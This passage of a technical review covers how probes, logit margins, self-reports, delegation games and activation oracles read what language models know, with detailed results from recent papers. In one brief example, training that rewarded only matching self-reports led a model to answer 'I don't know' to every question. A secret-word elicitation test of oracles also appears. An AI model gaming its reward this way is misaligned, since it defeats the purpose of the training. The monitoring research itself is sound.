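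Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning and asked the models why the problem was unanswerable. The models often explained the fault correctly, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the models had recognised it. This evidence is weak, because the models could learn from the question that a fault existed. In a better test, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning to ask for an answer. In more than half of the cases that had run out of tokens, the model abstained correctly at one of these interruptions.

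An informal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in July 2026 appears to show a much wider gap. A probe separated SelfAware's answerable and unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes), while the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. However, word counts alone come close to separating the classes in SelfAware, so the probe may have detected the style of the questions. The two figures therefore don't show that the model recognised the questions as unanswerable and answered anyway.

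The abstention figure also has problems. Llama abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions (27.4%) too, so its abstentions were unrelated to the labels. Some of these abstentions may have been sensible, because a question counts as "answerable" if somebody knows the answer, even if Llama doesn't. Many of the unanswerable questions, such as whether people invented mathematics, invite discussion, so a reply that discusses them isn't necessarily a mistake. A 3-billion-parameter model classified which replies were abstentions, and a person checked only 15 of its classifications. The results from Liu and colleagues are better evidence of a gap between detection and abstention, since a maths problem with a missing condition has a clearer correct response.

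Even there, the size of the gap depends on the model and the task. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of the same kind of probe on Qwen3 4B, with a prompt that told the model to stop if it found information missing. When the probe detected an unanswerable question, the system ended the reasoning and instructed the model to abstain. Abstention accuracy was 0.792 with the probe and 0.794 without it.

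## How prompt wording and answer format change the reading

The abstention tests used prompts with instructions for handling missing information, and other instructions could have given different results. Editing a prompt can affect a monitor in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

| What the edit does | Example | What happens to the scores | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes what the model computes | Asking for an immediate answer instead of written working | Their order changes | Collect new labels and refit the probe |
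| Moves the scores relative to the threshold | A wording that makes YES more likely for every item | Their order stays almost the same | Fit a new threshold |
| Breaks the link between the verdict and the answer symbol | "Answer B if the conclusion follows, otherwise A" | The model's output scores can reverse | Use labels with an ordinary meaning, such as YES and NO |

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) shows how much answer format can change a model's computation. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 91.6% of GSM8K problems when it could reply freely, presumably because it wrote out its working, but only 47.8% when it had to pick one of four options immediately. A linear probe trained to find the correct option in the activations reached only 50.3%. The model had mostly not worked out the answer in the multiple-choice format, so a new threshold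 or a better-placed probe would probably not have recovered much.

### A model that always says YES

The clearest example of an offset comes from Villuri and colleagues. They used 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out in 20 settings, for a total of 600 arguments. The model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers in one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion follows. Each argument appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a conclusion made wrong by a single edit. Most edits turn a positive claim into a negative one or the reverse, and a few swap two names. For example, a swap changes "the application builds and the module is marked as tested" to "the module builds and the application is marked as tested."

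Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 600 million parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 items, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Listing the two options in the opposite order didn't change any answers. The table compares it with two larger models from the same family.

| Measure | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when restricted to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
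| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the logit margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The *logit margin* is the model's output score for YES minus its score for NO. When restricted to these two words, the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. In the smallest model, all 1,200 margins were above zero, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above it. But the margins for true conclusions tended to be larger than those for foils, so a threshold above zero would have separated the two better.

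To correct this, Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the 30 argument patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 logits, so the corrected rule accepts a conclusion only if the model rates YES more than about 19 times as probable as NO. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. If the margins for true conclusions and foils formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.887 would allow about 80% accuracy at best, so the new threshold did about as well as any threshold on the margin could.

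Changing the threshold cannot close the remaining gap in ranking, where the margin scored 0.887 and the probe 0.964. That gap shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the largest. On this task, then, access to the activations mattered much less than access to the output scores.

The largest model instead wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free replies, and the scoring counted those replies as wrong. Reading the logit margin avoided this problem too.

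The probe partly detected how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe on the smallest model still reached an AUROC of 0.817. When the foil swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, keeping the same words and correct grammar, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. The activations therefore contain a signal about the argument, but the overall AUROC overstates how good that signal is.

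### Comparing 120 prompts

Villuri and colleagues then varied the prompt for five models from three families. They combined three phrasings, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options, which gave 120 configurations of model and prompt. In 90 of them, the answer labels were words whose meaning fits the verdict.

Across those 90, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Once the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero, the models scored at chance, however well their margins ranked the items. Much of this correlation follows from arithmetic. For example, a margin with an AUROC of 0.92 would give about 84% accuracy if the threshold were midway between the two groups, but 52% if it were offset by two standard deviations.

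The correlation alone therefore can't rule out that the wording also changed the ranking. Villuri and colleagues point out that each model's AUROC varied two to eight times less than its accuracy, but this comparison is loose because the two measures have different scales. Even though the margin's AUROC in Phi-3.5-mini varied only from 0.954 to 0.968, that difference could change the best achievable accuracy by about two percentage points if the scores are bell-shaped. The model's actual accuracy varied by five points. The evidence from Qwen3 4B is more convincing. Fitting a threshold for each prompt reduced the standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts from 0.107 to 0.022, so the offset caused most of its sensitivity to wording.

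A threshold fitted on one phrasing worked only partly on another. Accuracy was between 77% and 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and between 63% and 75% when their offsets differed by two standard deviations. A builder who edits the prompt should therefore refit the threshold, even if the probe or margin still ranks the items well. One shortcut, using the median margin as the threshold, gave 81% accuracy in the smallest model, but only because half of the conclusions were true. Another shortcut, an existing method that estimates a model's bias from prompts with meaningless placeholders, reached only 55.9%, and its estimate changed by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder.

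Adding worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as fitting the threshold. Four examples reduced the smallest model's offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised its accuracy to 81.9%, but the margin's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples still reordered some items, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without them was 0.79. This resembles the early P(True) result, where solved examples improved calibration more than ranking.

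Letting the model reason in writing before it answered raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably changed what the model computed.

In the other 30 configurations, the labels were arbitrary. The prompt might ask for "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they didn't. With this labeling and one order of the options, Qwen3 4B's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every foil above almost every true conclusion. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. The model had evidently distinguished true conclusions from foils but matched them to the wrong letters. Reversing the scores would correct the ranking for that prompt, but the ranking might not be backwards with the options in the other order.

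The offset doesn't seem to come from chat training. Before that training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations on a similar prompt, while the 4-billion-parameter model had almost none.

### Diagnosing a prompt that gives poor answers

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to find out why a model's answers are uninformative. The procedure needs labelled items, ideally half of them positive, and a prompt that the model can answer with one of two words.

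1. Record the model's answers, its logit margins and its activations. Continue if the answers are close to chance.
2. Calculate the margin's AUROC. If it is high, the problem is an offset. Fit a threshold on some of the items and check it on kinds of item that the fitting didn't include.
3. If the margin's AUROC is close to 0.5, train a probe and test it on new kinds of item. A high AUROC means that the activations contain a verdict that the output scores miss, so the monitor has to read the activations.
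4. If the probe's AUROC is also close to 0.5, a linear probe can't find a verdict in the activations. Another threshold won't help, but a larger model or written reasoning might.

Because arbitrary letters can reverse the margin, a builder who finds that its AUROC is far below 0.5 should first try labels with an ordinary meaning. The problems can also occur together. The smallest model had both a large offset and a margin that missed some of what the probe could read.

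Villuri and colleagues built a second task from paths on a grid to test whether the procedure could give a null result when there was no signal to read. An ant starts at the origin and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and the model must classify a proposed final position as correct or incorrect. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone gives no information about whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

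Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES to every question. On paths of four to six moves, the AUROC was 0.538 for its margin and 0.581 for the probe. With 1,600 items, 0.581 is probably a real signal, but far too weak for a monitor. On paths of two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, so the model had partly computed the position, but much of that information did not reach its output scores. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the margin reached 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

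Both tasks are synthetic and in English, and the largest model has 8 billion parameters. The labels are exact, whereas those for most monitoring tasks contain errors. These experiments show that an offset can look like hidden knowledge, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Knowledge that the output scores may miss

Other experiments found much larger gaps between activations and outputs. Villuri and colleagues cite *Inside-Out* (2025), in which Gekhman and colleagues scored possible answers to factual questions using either the model's hidden states or its token probabilities. The scores based on hidden states were better, with a relative gap of 40%.

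The difference may arise partly because open questions have no single offset. In the YES-or-NO task, a bias towards YES raises every margin by a similar amount and leaves their order unchanged. When a model compares "Canberra" with "Sydney", a general tendency to write "Sydney" raises only that answer's score and can change the order. Correcting this would take a separate adjustment for every possible answer, so a probe could have a real advantage.

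Park and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions, which have few enough options to examine such biases. They trained two linear probes on the same activations, taken at the end of the prompt. The knowledge probe predicts the correct option, and the prediction probe predicts the option the model will choose. The table gives the model's accuracy, then the knowledge probe's.

| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
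|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8% → 80.1% | 56.7% → 76.3% |
| BBQ, age questions (stereotypes) | 83.2% → 92.5% | 59.9% → 89.1% |
| GSM8K with four options | 47.8% → 50.3% | 32.6% → 36.6% |
| MMLU, science and maths questions | 65.2% → 65.4% | 54.7% → 54.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9% → 90.9% | 85.0% → 85.2% |

The gap is large for misconceptions and stereotypes and almost zero for most tests of knowledge. It also persists in a somewhat larger model. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 14B got 71.6% of the questions right, while the knowledge probe got 85.8%.

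Park and colleagues conclude that models often encode the right answer but fail to use it. Results on BBQ suggest a simpler explanation for part of this gap. In about half of BBQ's questions, the text doesn't give enough information to tell who did what, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13% to 27% of cases, while the knowledge probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A bias against "undetermined" would produce this pattern, and adding a constant to that option's score might remove much of the gap. Park and colleagues compared their correction with two other interventions on the model, but not with this adjustment.

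Part of the probe's advantage may also come from training on labelled questions from the benchmark it is tested on. It can learn that the cautious option is often correct in TruthfulQA, or that "undetermined" is often correct in BBQ. The model gets no such training. A classifier that sees only the question and the options would show how much of the advantage comes from these patterns.

Park and colleagues also report that the directions used by the two probes are 60 to 80 degrees apart in the middle layers and nearly 90 degrees apart in the later ones. Right angles alone can't prove that the signals are separate. When the activations were projected onto each set of directions and compared, the two signals overlapped considerably, scoring 0.4 to 0.8 across layers, compared with at most about 0.2 for random directions.

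Their correction, called KAPPA, changes an activation h by the smallest amount that makes the prediction probe's scores equal the knowledge probe's scores. Leaving out the constants in the probes, the new activation h′ has to satisfy

W(prediction)ᵀ h′ = W(knowledge)ᵀ h

where each W holds one probe's weights, with a column for each option. The best version raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. This shows that the prediction directions affect the model's choice, but not where the knowledge probe's verdict came from, because the correction would also push the model towards an answer that the probe had picked from a regularity in the benchmark. The effect was smaller in another format. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, KAPPA raised accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

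These experiments are consistent with the verification results. Output scores can contain almost all the information a probe finds when the choice is between YES and NO, but much less when there are several answers with different biases. In both cases, the probe should have to outperform output scores that have been given the best simple correction, which is one offset for YES and NO or one for each recurring option.

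### What a query brings out

The output scores also depend on what the prompt asks about. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What do your logits know?* with models that take images as well as text. They showed each model scenes containing three to ten simple objects and asked whether a particular object, such as a blue cylinder, was there. They then trained linear probes to predict properties of that object, and of the rest of the scene, from either the activations or the highest output scores for the first word of the reply.

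The table gives results for Llama 3.2 11B. The first four columns show accuracies averaged over the possible values, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe reads | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the best layer | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| About 80 highest logits | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
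| Logits for "yes" and "no" only | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.78 |
| Uninformed guess | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The activations contained information about the whole scene, including objects that the question didn't mention. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained almost none of it, though they did contain some information about visual noise in the image, which can change the model's answer. The wider set of logits contained much more, including properties the question hadn't named, but probes read the named properties more accurately.

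The experiment concerns objects in images, not whether a model knows an answer. If self-knowledge works the same way, a monitor based on the YES-or-NO margin can detect only what the prompt asks about. The prompt would then have to ask directly whether the passage contains the answer or whether the proposed answer is correct. A probe can target something the prompt doesn't mention, but asking about it may still help, as it did for some of the truth probes Poulis and colleagues tested.

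Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, followed a request through the layers of a model. They asked the model questions such as which continent Kenya is in. At the last token of the prompt, they separated the request (which country the question is about) from the answer (which continent the country is in). To find the continent information, they averaged activations separately for countries in Africa, Asia and Europe and took the differences between the averages. To find the request, they subtracted the activation for one country's question from the activation for another's and removed the part that reflected the continents. They also removed a direction associated with choosing between two items listed in the prompt.

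In Qwen 2.5 3B, which has 36 layers, the request direction showed which of the two countries the question was about from the first layer onwards. Until layer 28, removing or reversing it affected the answer no more than random changes did. The continent information developed in between, favouring the correct continent on 69.8% of questions at layer 21 and 96.9% at layer 28. A probe that reads too early can therefore identify the question perfectly before the model has finished retrieving the answer. A monitor that relies on such a probe can end up measuring the topic instead of the model's knowledge.

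The request direction captures only part of what determines which fact the model selects. Reversing this direction at layer 32 made the model prefer the other country's continent on 15 of 96 questions, while replacing the whole activation with the one from the question about the other country did so on all 96.

A query can also bring out a fact that it doesn't ask for. Wei and colleagues gave a version of Qwen 2.5 3B without chat training the names of two countries and asked for the capital of one. They changed the part of the activation that tracked which country the question was about, and could steer the model to either capital from the same altered activation. At the best layer, the full test succeeded on 28 of 40 questions in one group and 34 of 44 in another. Both capitals were evidently available, so a probe could pick up the one that the question didn't ask for. None of the three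 chat models they tested met the criteria for this result, so it may not be general.

The continent information depends partly on the answer format. Wei and colleagues calculated the change that moves an activation from "Africa" to "Asia", using prompts that asked for the continent's name. When they applied this change to prompts that asked for an adjective, it shifted the answer from "African" towards "Asian" in all three chat models. The same change usually failed when the answers were made-up codes, such as "dax" for Africa. Across the three models, it worked for only one of the 11 sets of codes with which the model answered correctly before the intervention.

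This fits the reversal that Villuri and colleagues found with arbitrary letters. A direction fitted with natural answer words may not work when the model has to translate its answer into a symbol. But Wei and colleagues applied the change at a late layer (the last one in Llama 3.2 3B), where the model may already have translated the continent into its code. Applying it at an earlier layer might have given better transfer. Most of their evidence also comes from one kind of fact in models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

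### Asking for a one-word answer

The answer format can also strengthen the signal. Seo and colleagues' method, SCAO (Semantic Compression by Answering in One word), adds the instruction "you must answer in one word" and averages the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply.

The instruction is used because an ordinary reply often starts with words that give no information about the answer. Asked to explain *Breaking Dawn*, Llama 3 8B tends to begin by repeating the title, and it can assign that opening a high probability whether or not it knows the book. With the one-word instruction, its most likely first token was "Tw", the start of "Twilight", the book's series. Seo and colleagues write that, in a set of such requests, the first token repeated part of the subject's name in 84.5% of ordinary replies and 12.1% of one-word replies, but their table swaps the two figures.

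The table gives the AUROC of the first-token probabilities for Llama 3 8B.

| Questions | Ordinary prompt | One-word prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (trivia) | 0.649 | 0.721 |
| HotpotQA | 0.749 | 0.777 |
| ParaRel, same topics in training and test | 0.710 | 0.692 |
| ParaRel, different topics | 0.595 | 0.731 |
| Requests for long explanations | 0.495 | 0.629 |

The instruction improved the ranking in four of the five rows, most of all on the unfamiliar ParaRel topics. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model improved there by a similar amount, from 0.599 to 0.745. An offset can't explain these gains, because it would leave the AUROC unchanged. With the instruction, the first token usually belongs to the answer, so its probability better indicates whether the model has one, even if the model knows no more than before.

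The improvement is mainly in the output probabilities. Seo and colleagues also gave a classifier both the activations and the first-token probabilities. Using one-word probabilities raised its AUROC from 0.731 to 0.761 on unfamiliar ParaRel topics, but only from 0.888 to 0.890 on familiar ones.

The method suits questions with short factual answers. For long explanations, an AUROC of 0.629 is still weak. One word also can't serve as the reply, so the system would have to run the model once for the score and again for the explanation. A single score could not show which claims in the explanation were wrong.

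## Asking the model, or a reader of its activations, in words

Unlike a probe, a plain question seems to need no labelled examples. A builder can ask the monitored model whether it knows an answer, or pass its activations to a second language model trained to describe them and ask that model instead. In both cases the question replaces the probe's direction, so the result can depend on the question's wording.

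### "Do you know the answer?"

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed KAPPA, asked models about each trivia question twice. For the direct question, they told the model to answer in keywords. For the meta question, they asked the model in a separate conversation whether it knew the answer, and told it to reply "Yes" only if it was sure. The model couldn't see its direct answer in that conversation, so it couldn't simply judge that text.

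They scored the replies with a measure from psychology:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model says "Yes" to questions it gets right, and the false alarm rate is how often it says "Yes" to questions it gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. If the model's confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong answers, a general tendency to say "Yes" raises the converted values of both rates equally and leaves d′ unchanged.

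The results for Gemini 3 Flash show why this correction matters. Its "Yes" or "No" matched the outcome on 90.7% of questions, the highest rate among three commercial models. But the published rates imply that the model output "Yes" for 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong, which gives a d′ of only 0.68. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the outcome less often but had a higher d′, about 0.95.

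Park and colleagues then trained smaller models to do better. In each round they made 32 randomly altered copies of a model, scored every copy on both questions, and moved the model's weights towards those of the higher-scoring copies. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for a "Yes" or "No" that matched the outcome. When they rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every direct question, since "No" was then always right.

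The table gives results before and after training. The AUROC comes from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than from the word the model wrote.

| Model | d′ | AUROC | Accuracy on the direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 0.67 → 0.75 | 43% → 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 0.60 → 0.75 | 36% → 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.75 | 50% → 61% |

The smallest model's d′ overstates its improvement. If the two distributions are normal with equal variance, a d′ of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56, but this model's output probabilities already gave an AUROC of 0.67 before training. Part of the gain came from the written replies starting to reflect a ranking that those probabilities already contained. In the two larger models, accuracy rose by more than ten points, so the figures from before and after training also refer to different sets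 of known questions.

The training used only English trivia. When Park and colleagues tested the smallest model in other languages, d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. The model got under 10% of the questions right in each language, so there was little knowledge to detect. The offset also differed between languages. The published figures imply that the trained model said "Yes" to about 97% of the questions it got wrong in Chinese, 65% in Spanish and 36% in Korean. A translated self-report prompt will therefore probably need a new threshold.

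The gains carried over only partly to reasoning. On school science questions, d′ after training was between 0.22 and 0.53, compared with at least 0.93 on trivia. Park and colleagues point out that a person often can't tell whether a problem is solvable before trying it. This fits with how poorly probes forecast before a model has written out its steps.

Another prompt combined the two questions by requiring the model to either answer or return "I don't know". Before training, three results for the 3-billion-parameter model all agreed on only 29% of questions: whether its direct answer was correct, whether it said "Yes" or "No" when asked separately, and whether it answered or declined under the combined prompt. After training they agreed on 60%, although the training had not included the combined prompt.

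### Letting the model hand a question over

A model's decisions can also reveal a confidence signal. In the delegate game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model is told to maximise its team's score and either answers each question or passes it to a teammate. The prompt includes a record of how often the teammate answered earlier questions correctly. The model has already answered the game's questions in a separate test, so the experimenter can check whether it passes the ones it got wrong to the teammate.

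Question format seemed to matter more than subject in the game. The first datasets were GPQA, multiple-choice science problems that require reasoning, and SimpleQA, factual questions with short answers. An interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that eight of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating on GPQA, but only two did on SimpleQA. This gap could have reflected an advantage for reasoning over facts or the difference in format, so the experiment added a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on factual questions succeeded with multiple choice, and most models did much worse on reasoning questions with short answers.

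That conclusion was also premature, because the gain in accuracy depends on more than the signal. A model with a good signal can still delegate too many or too few questions. It can also change its answer between the test and the game, and how much this hurts accuracy depends on the question format. A guess among four options is right about a quarter of the time, while a guessed name or date is almost always wrong. According to the interim report, GPT-4o lost its advantage on SimpleQA by answering too often, Claude 3 Haiku by delegating too often, and DeepSeek's model by changing right answers to wrong ones.

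To isolate the signal, the report correlated each decision to answer or delegate with whether the model had been right in the earlier test, which removed most of the difference between datasets. Ackerman's larger study covered 17 models and also controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length. The highest correlation was 0.3. He found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (p = 0.32) or between multiple choice and short answers (p = 0.08), though the second result does not rule out a modest effect of format.

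A low correlation can come from decision bias as well as from a missing signal. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right and its confidence has a d′ of 1. If it answers half of the questions and delegates the rest, the correlation is about 0.38. If it answers 95% of them with the same signal, the correlation falls to about 0.18. OpenAI's models usually answered more often than they should have, GPT-5 most of all, and Ackerman suggests that this bias may explain GPT-5's weak result. Reporting d′ as well would have made the comparison between models fairer.

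Some of the weakness also comes from how knowledge was measured, because one right or wrong answer is a noisy label. Ackerman therefore also measured how widely a model had spread its probability over the options in the earlier test. On multiple-choice questions, this uncertainty correlated with the decision to delegate at nearly 0.5 in the best model, again with no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions.

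Even so, the models used the signal poorly. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation predicted it in the wrong direction. For instance, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. A delegation prompt is therefore a weak substitute for a monitor, even when it shows that a model's decisions use some information about its own accuracy.

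### Does a self-report draw on the model's internal state?

When a model is asked whether it knows where the Eiffel Tower is and correctly answers "Yes", it may be using its own internal state, as when Gemma's stated confidence depended on the activation at the newline after its answer. Or it may be judging from the text that most people know this. Researchers disagree about how much evidence there is that models use their internal states.

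In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can report that a concept was inserted into its activations. They didn't test factual knowledge. While a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion parameters processed the first turn of a conversation, they added a vector for a concept, such as love or bread, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The conversation's text was the same with and without the injection, so the text alone couldn't give the answer.

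With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8% and 39.9%. The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5 with the plain question and by about 80 with the document. The document therefore did more than make the model more likely to say "yes" overall, which would have left the effect of the injection on the odds about the same.

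Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers, a technique called the *logit lens*. The difference between injected and normal conversations appeared around layer 48 and peaked between layers 58 and 62, where "yes" became very likely after an injection. The difference then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, so a test of only the written reply to the plain question would have missed it.

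The best prompt was hard to predict. A vague question about whether some concept seemed salient gave 68% balanced accuracy without any document and 84% with meaningless filler text, the highest of the 24 prompts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%, so a prompt that brings out a signal in one model can apparently suppress or reverse it in another.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that evidence of this kind doesn't yet establish introspection. For that, they require that the input alone not be enough to produce the right report, and that the model represent something about its own state instead of merely being affected by it.

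Some published successes fail the first condition. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which a model was given example sentences labelled according to its own activations and had to label new ones. A simple classifier trained on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the model. In another experiment, the labels reflected whether a model's stored knowledge prevailed over a false statement in the prompt. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 0.50 for Llama 3 70B and 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B, while the models themselves scored 0.46 and 0.48.

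They also replaced meaningful labels with labels based on an arbitrary direction in the activations, and the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. This supports their explanation, but a model could have access to some of its states even if it can't learn an arbitrary one from examples.

Injected concepts satisfy the first condition by design, so Singh and colleagues tested the second. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the two. Their reports may therefore reflect that something is unusual rather than that someone has changed an activation.

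The Qwen model could also often pick the injected concept from a list of nine, which a general signal that something is abnormal can't explain. It identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread". Still, a leftover trace of the injected concept could make the model more likely to output the concept's name, even if the model doesn't represent that anyone tampered with its activations.

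For a monitor, only the first condition matters. A self-report that tracks how hard a question looks adds nothing to a text baseline. The d′ measure corrects for a tendency to say "Yes", but not for reliance on visible difficulty. Park and colleagues partly addressed this problem by teaching a model invented facts before the self-knowledge training, which raised d′ on those facts from 0.20 to 0.65. But the model might have recognised questions from the earlier training without retrieving their answers. A classifier given only the question would be a useful comparison for this too.

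### How an activation oracle works

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to examine and train a small set of added weights. The copy's prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the copy's second layer, they add one activation v from the examined model to the copy's own activation h at each placeholder:

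h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The added vector keeps the direction of v but takes the length of h. This lets an oracle accept activations from different layers without adjustment, but it discards any information in their length, including the small difference that Cheang and colleagues found at people's names.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, it answers questions about hidden instructions that the examined model received. In others, it predicts the words before or after the point where the activations came from. The rest are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, including whether a statement is true. Whether a statement is true is a different question from whether the model will answer correctly, so a builder who asks about self-knowledge is relying on the oracle to handle a question unlike those it was trained on.

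Oracles can handle some unfamiliar questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They wrote two questions for each task and reported results for the better one, which they chose on separate validation prompts, so the published accuracy reflects a small search over wordings.

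### The same activations, three questions

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) measured how much the wording can matter. Jo asked Qwen3 8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but 95% of the model's recommendations were to walk.

Jo took activations from 16 replies that recommended walking, starting at the words that stated the recommendation, and varied only the question to the oracle. Because the activations came from text that contained the answer, this was a *positive control*, a test that a working method should pass.

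| Question to the oracle | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "What answer is this model going to give?" | 2 |
| "What is the model recommending?" | 7 |
| "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" | 11 |

Someone who had tried only the first question would have concluded that the activations held no readable answer. Jo suspects that the oracle's training prepared it to choose between two options but not to make an open prediction. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between two and 11, but it could easily explain the difference between seven and 11.

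Offering two options also makes the oracle choose one even when the activations are unrelated to the question. Given activations from unrelated prompts, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable cases, so its "walk" answers are informative but its "drive" answers are weak evidence. Among six replies in which the model recommended driving, the oracle got only three right, even after the recommendation had begun. The successful wording therefore passed its control only for "walk".

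Jo then used that wording just before the recommendation. The oracle's answer was "walk" for ten of the 16 replies that went on to recommend walking, and for five of the six that went on to recommend driving. Jo reads this as a default towards walking that longer reasoning sometimes overrides. But the oracle is itself a version of Qwen3 8B, which nearly always recommends walking, so it could instead have identified the topic from the activations and answered the car-wash question by itself. Tests on activations from unrelated prompts can't rule this out. Either way, the oracle's answer at this point didn't distinguish replies that recommended walking from those that recommended driving.

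### Scoring candidates instead of reading free text

A larger study supports the case for closed questions. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, used 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the examined model and three questions to the oracle, for 6,000 cases per oracle. They compared free answers with *forced choice*, which takes whichever of the 20 words the oracle assigns the highest probability. They also compared ways to measure confidence. In the table, "written" is a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes, "label" is the probability it assigns to the phrase "very high", and "agreement" is the share of 20 sampled answers that match the most common one.

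| Oracle | Accuracy, free text → forced choice | AUROC: written | AUROC: label | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 65% | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% → 53% | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% → 59% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% → 55% | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

In almost all its wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In a third to a half of those cases, forced choice found the right word, so the information had reached the oracle's output scores but generic words had scored higher. An oracle can therefore fail to put into words something that is detectable in a model's activations.

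The oracles' written confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 2's oracle wrote "100" in almost every case, and Qwen3.6's oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The probabilities they assigned to the fixed labels did separate right answers from wrong ones. The smallest Qwen model in the self-report experiment had a milder version of the same problem, since its probabilities ranked its answers better than its written replies did.

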